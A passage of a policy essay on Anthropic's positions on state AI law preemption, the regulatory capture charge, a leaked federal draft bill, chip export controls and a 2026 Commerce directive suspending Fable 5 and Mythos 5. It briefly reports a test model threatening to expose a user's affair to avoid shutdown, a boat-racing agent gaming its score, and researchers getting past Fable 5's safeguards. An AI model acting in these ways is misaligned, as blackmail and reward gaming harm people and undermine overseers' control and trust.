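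The House of Representatives voted for something close to this last option in May 2025, when it put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* on 5 June. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead. His main example was a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. He wanted the public to learn of such results whether or not a company chose to publish them.

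The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The Center for American Progress (2025) attributes the moratorium's failure to drafting flaws and procedural problems, including vague language that reached further than the sponsors admitted, so the margin is not evidence that senators agreed with Anthropic.

A week after the vote, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency standard. The standard would require large developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests for each new model, make it illegal to lie about compliance, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic suggested applying it only to developers with at least about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment, so that smaller start-ups would be exempt.

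### Clark's essay and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Clark published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay based on a talk he had given in Berkeley. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark room and turns on the light. The child finds only furniture, but Clark wrote that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He recalled an OpenAI experiment in which a system learning a boat-racing game drove its burning boat in circles because that scored more points than finishing the race. Clark expected AI to become very powerful and thought people should be both hopeful and afraid. He urged AI companies to listen to the public's worries and share more of what they know.

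David Sacks answered on social media that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means using regulation to hold back rivals. He said the company was chiefly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei replied a week later, in the statement that also cited his Republican hires. He said that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and has no reason to harm them.

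The texts of the laws support Anthropic's side of the argument about start-ups. SB 1047 applied to companies that could spend $100 million training a single model, and SB 53 applies its full set of duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so neither threshold describes a small business. Complying with SB 53 mainly takes staff time to write and publish documents, and its largest fine would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Anthropic's own proposal would have covered companies with $100 million in revenue, but these are still not the firms Sacks described. Anthropic also did not start the push for state AI laws. Wiener introduced SB 1047 without its support, and the company spent that summer trying to narrow the bill.

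A more careful version of the charge would be about large rivals. The California State Senate's release on SB 53 describes the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law to create a "level playing field". Anthropic already had a published safety plan, so the law required few changes from it, while a competitor with a vague plan or none would have to catch up. This is a real advantage for Anthropic, but a company that believed safety plans work and feared being undercut by firms without them would likely want the same thing, so the advantage doesn't tell us much about motive.

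If a law's threshold relies only on computing power, the law will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Sacks later warned that such a threshold would weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). SB 53's revenue test mostly avoids this problem. Amodei says he studied the economics of regulation to check whether the criticism about regulatory capture was sound. He accepts that capture happens in some industries but thinks the argument makes almost no sense for AI rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he treats the accusation as a harm the company suffers for supporting regulation.

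### The executive order and the election money

After the moratorium failed, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025, and in December he signed an executive order meant to produce it. An executive order can't cancel state laws, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and told officials to draft a bill for Congress.

*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes the order's quick effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, the court blocked enforcement three days later, and Colorado's legislators moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

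Anthropic would accept preemption only once a federal standard is in place. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) makes a reasonable case for acting sooner. It argues that a limited period of preemption would give companies a single, predictable standard while Congress worked out a permanent one, though Congress may never finish that work.

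In February 2026 Anthropic supported that condition with a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group led by two former congressmen, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. Anthropic's donations have since reached $40 million. The group supports transparency rules and opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

Public First Action and its allied political committees spent money on candidates from both parties. They ran early advertisements for two Republicans, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee and had led the effort to remove the moratorium. They also supported Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York, who wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The group has other donors, so nobody outside it can trace Anthropic's money to a particular advertisement.

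Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a political committee funded mostly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. It wants light federal rules to replace state ones. It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and chose Bores as its first target. Meta separately put $65 million into committees for state elections. Amodei has said openly that Anthropic was funding opposition to Leading the Future. Even at $40 million, Anthropic was spending much less than the other side.

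### The bills of 2026 and the leaked draft

The White House published its outline for a federal AI law on 20 March 2026, with preemption of state laws at its centre, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the largest developers twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Bullock (2026),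 in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

On 10 June, Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, as Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported. The tests were part of its new Advanced AI Framework, which goes beyond transparency to independent evaluation, as American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) describes. The framework would also let the government block dangerous models. This was a big change from 2024, when Anthropic wanted the state to stay out of safety plans, though Amodei had told Newsom then that prescriptive rules might make sense in as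 little as two or three years.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Anthropic meanwhile turned its framework into legislative text and gave the draft to a few congressional offices, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's provisions. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the developers' models, and the developers could pay them.

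The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among them. Anthropic was offering to give up a law it had endorsed, and another in a state where Amodei claims a key role. Hashim says that FRONTIER would preempt much the same laws, but that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

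Charlie Bullock also found the federal half too weak to justify the trade. Evaluators could certify themselves, so he expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court had to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, but the proposal did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. If any of Anthropic's proposals deserves the charge of regulatory capture, it is this one rather than the laws that angered Sacks, because here the company was drafting the limits on its own regulator.

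Amodei defends the role of the courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax, while one that must justify each decision to a judge has to be rigorous. This is plausible for routine approvals but less convincing for emergencies. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the government should respond to an emergency by taking the model down first and arguing afterwards.

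### Which preemption Anthropic accepts

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the most exact account of its position in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a "very strong federal standard", one generally stronger and broader than the states could achieve, and that even then preemption should be narrow. He accepts a single national rule for publicly disclosing tests and reporting incidents. States would keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers and their common law on liability, and any ambiguity in the text would favour them. He promised to rewrite the draft to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

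In December, Amodei went further. He admitted that the preemption language had been too broad, said he had never read the draft, and took responsibility for the mistakes. Anthropic will now judge bills by the five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): internal risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and the power to hold back unsafe models. He said federal law should serve mainly as a floor.

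The word "mainly" matters because a pure floor would let California require more disclosure than Congress does, while Cimino's single national rule would not. Anthropic has not said which it would choose for disclosure and incident reporting, the subjects SB 53 covers.

Cimino's practical reason for accepting some preemption was that certain members of Congress won't vote for an AI law without it. That reason will be somewhat weaker once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A group of Democrats has already introduced a bill to forbid federal preemption of state AI laws, according to Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*. But they would still need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

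## Anthropic's position on export controls

Existing law lets the Commerce Department limit what American companies sell abroad without waiting for Congress, and since October 2022 the department has used that power to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Anthropic wants stricter limits, which has put it in conflict with Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use.

Export controls focus on chips because strong AI models need so many of them, both to train and to answer users, and few companies can make them. American firms design the best chips, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that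 manufacturers probably produced a hundred times as many. China has plenty of electricity and engineers, so he called chips and the tools for making them the biggest factor the United States could control.

### Amodei's argument

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and reportedly cost far less to train. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that they mattered more than ever. His case has five steps:

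1. More computing power produces better models. As an illustration, he supposed that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent.
2. Efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, but companies spend the savings on training better models.
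3. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. China can't soon make enough good chips itself, and it can't smuggle millions of them. A trade worth $1 billion can stay hidden, but one worth $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder to hide.
5. If China gets the chips anyway, it could put more of its talent and industry into military uses of AI and take the lead. If it doesn't, the United States and its allies will lead, perhaps for a long time, because AI can help to build better AI.

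On this view, DeepSeek was no surprise. Amodei judged that its main model matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual trend. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips. He thought it had bought some before the United States banned them and others that were still legal, and had probably obtained the rest from smugglers. Clark (2025) gave the House committee on China a similar account of the chips behind R1.

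The weakest step in the argument is from chips to abilities, because a company can also get a strong model by copying one (distillation). Amodei took no position on distillation in that essay. By May 2026, Anthropic had named it in *2028* (2026), along with smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, as the reason Chinese developers had stayed close behind. Anthropic described the American lead as "at least several months" and hoped that closing these routes would extend it to between one and two years. If developers short of chips can stay that close, chip controls alone delay them less than Amodei's five steps suggest.

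The evidence that controls slowed China down is also mixed. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, since late 2021, the computing power used to train models had grown fivefold a year at American developers and threefold at Chinese ones. But the Chinese slowdown began about a year before the October 2022 controls, so the controls can't have started it, though they may have prolonged it.

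### The changes Anthropic asked for

In March 2025, Anthropic urged the White House to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that the controls didn't cover, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The administration stopped those sales the next month.

Anthropic's most detailed requests concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, adversaries such as China faced strict ones, and most countries were in the middle tier, which capped how many chips they could buy. Anthropic supported the rule in a submission of 29 April 2025 and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it.

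| Subject | What Anthropic wanted |
|---|---|
| Small orders | Lower the limit of 1,700 H100 chips (about $40 million worth) below which middle-tier buyers needed no licence |
| Large data centres | Before a country with a high smuggling risk could host more than 50,000 chips from US companies, make it align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop its companies working with the Chinese military |
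| Other middle-tier countries | Let those with secure data centres and good controls buy more chips |
| Enforcement | More money and staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls |
| Model weights | Limit exports of some weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Timing | Keep the rule and its 15 May deadline in place during any revision |

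Other technology companies disliked the rule. Oracle (2025), which sells cloud computing, called it "incomprehensible and unworkable" and argued that American firms win by selling widely. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

The administration later moved further from Anthropic's position. In December 2025 Chhabra asked senators to resist selling China chips like Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Within weeks the government was preparing to license them in large numbers. Oren Cass called the reversal inexplicable in testimony published by American Compass.

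Chhabra also asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, including parts and repairs. He considered these controls the most durable source of leverage, because a country can stockpile chips but needs the equipment to keep making them.

### Chhabra's case for a large lead

Chhabra's argument depends less than Amodei's on when powerful AI will arrive. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview recorded in September 2025, he described three races in which he thinks chips matter: to build the best models, to spread American technology around the world, and to put AI to use in the economy and the armed forces.

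Chhabra disputed the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. He said China's industrial policy is to "buy it until you can make it", then push out the foreign supplier and compete with it abroad. He thought there was almost no chance of stopping China from developing its own chips, whatever America sold it. Anthropic and Google had already learned to train models on chips other than Nvidia's, and he expected a determined state could do the same.

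Chhabra also defended the goal of "as large of a lead as possible". After the Cold War, American officials often let other countries buy technology a couple of generations behind the best. He thinks this made sense when the United States had no major rival, but not now that China is preparing for a possible war with it. He accepts that controls will hurt some ordinary commerce, since most of the chips have civilian uses.

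Chhabra testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 17 February 2026 about India's place in the US-China rivalry. He called India the most important "swing state" in the technology contest, New Kerala reported. He appeared as a fellow of the Hoover Institution (Chhabra, 2026, *Testimony of Tarun Chhabra*), so his testimony is not a statement of Anthropic's policy. Those he thanked in his opening remarks included the commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, who had joined Anthropic's Advisory Council the year before.

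### The bills of 2026 and distillation

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for January to March 2026 lists one bill specifically about export controls, the AI OVERWATCH Act. The *Lobbying Report* for April to June adds two more. Both reports also list the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had abandoned a year earlier.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |
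| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported chips are, and make sellers report diverted ones | Introduced in the Senate in May 2025 |
| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China | Introduced in the House in 2026 |

*2028*, which Anthropic published while all three bills were before Congress, calls for action on smuggling and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, but it doesn't endorse any of the bills by name. Chhabra had opposed the chip sales that the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block. Anthropic probably lobbied for all three bills.

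Anthropic has been more open about distillation. AI developers often use distillation on their own models, training a small one to imitate a larger one. Anthropic objects to Chinese developers opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train on them. It wants Congress to state that this is illegal, and it wants AI companies to be able to share evidence of it more easily with each other and the government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill on the subject in 2026.

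Anthropic presents distillation as a national security problem, but it's also a commercial one, since it lets a rival sell a cheap imitation of Claude.

### The objections of Nvidia and others

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that shutting American chips out of China leaves the market to Huawei and speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls. *2028* cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The forecast is good evidence that China isn't about to catch up, but it doesn't show how Huawei would have done if its customers could also have bought Nvidia's best chips.

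Whether a stronger Huawei in the 2030s is an acceptable result of export controls depends on when powerful AI arrives. It is acceptable if the next few years are decisive, but much harder to justify if progress is slower. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, questions the idea of a race to a decisive point. He told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for human-level general AI and care more about putting AI to use (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

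Nvidia has also dismissed Anthropic's smuggling stories as tall tales. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) mentioned processors hidden in a false pregnancy bump and others packed with live lobsters. Nvidia was right to question some of the evidence. The source Anthropic cites for the pregnancy story describes Intel desktop processors, not AI chips. Anthropic's submission also cites 53,000 smuggled chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, when an H100 cost more than $20,000.

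Better evidence of smuggling has since appeared. In February 2026 American enforcement officials acknowledged to Congress that smugglers were getting advanced AI chips out of the country, New Kerala reported. Prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At Amodei's rough price of $1 billion for 50,000 chips, that would be up to 125,000 chips, more than twice DeepSeek's reported stock but far short of the millions in his argument. Legal access may be a larger gap in the controls than smuggling. *2028* cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the controls don't prevent.

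A third objection is that Anthropic profits from the controls. They hold back its Chinese competitors and cost it little, because American AI companies can't sell in China anyway, as the Coalition for a Prosperous America points out. Anthropic's submission says that American developers are short of chips, so they might buy any that Nvidia can't sell to China.

In September 2025, Anthropic gave up some revenue when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. It then asked the US government to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to all leading American developers' models, which would stop Anthropic's rivals from gaining those customers.

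People with no obvious stake in Anthropic make the same case for chip controls. One is David Feith, who worked on technology and national security at the National Security Council and defended the controls in his 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Nvidia has at least as large a commercial interest in the controls as Anthropic does, so neither company's motives settle whether they are good policy.

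### The 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to Anthropic itself. The company had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyberdefence. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

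On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including foreigners on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

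Neither fits the order easily. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies for years that using software over the internet is not an export, and a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the negotiations. On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

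Lutnick's letter gave three commitments by Anthropic as the reason for lifting the controls, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The company would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also promised the government early access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power for joint research.

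Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company also said that weaker models could find the same flaws. The statement is broadly consistent with Anthropic's support for chip controls. The Diffusion Rule also restricted sales to most of the world, but the government published it with stated limits, invited comments and gave companies months to prepare, whereas the directive was a confidential letter to one company that took effect immediately.

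Still, Anthropic had helped make the case for such controls. Six months earlier, Chhabra had told senators that remote access to American models was a loophole in export controls. The Harvard Law Review suggests that the government could cite the danger of distillation, which Anthropic had often warned about, to argue that letting people use a model amounts to handing over the technology.

Anthropic also wanted stronger evidence of danger before the government restricted Anthropic's product than it had wanted for chips, where it supported restrictions based on forecasts. One could argue that withdrawing a product already in use does more immediate harm than blocking a new sale. Nvidia might object that blocking sales also does immediate harm, since by Anthropic's account Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20 chips before the ban Anthropic had requested.
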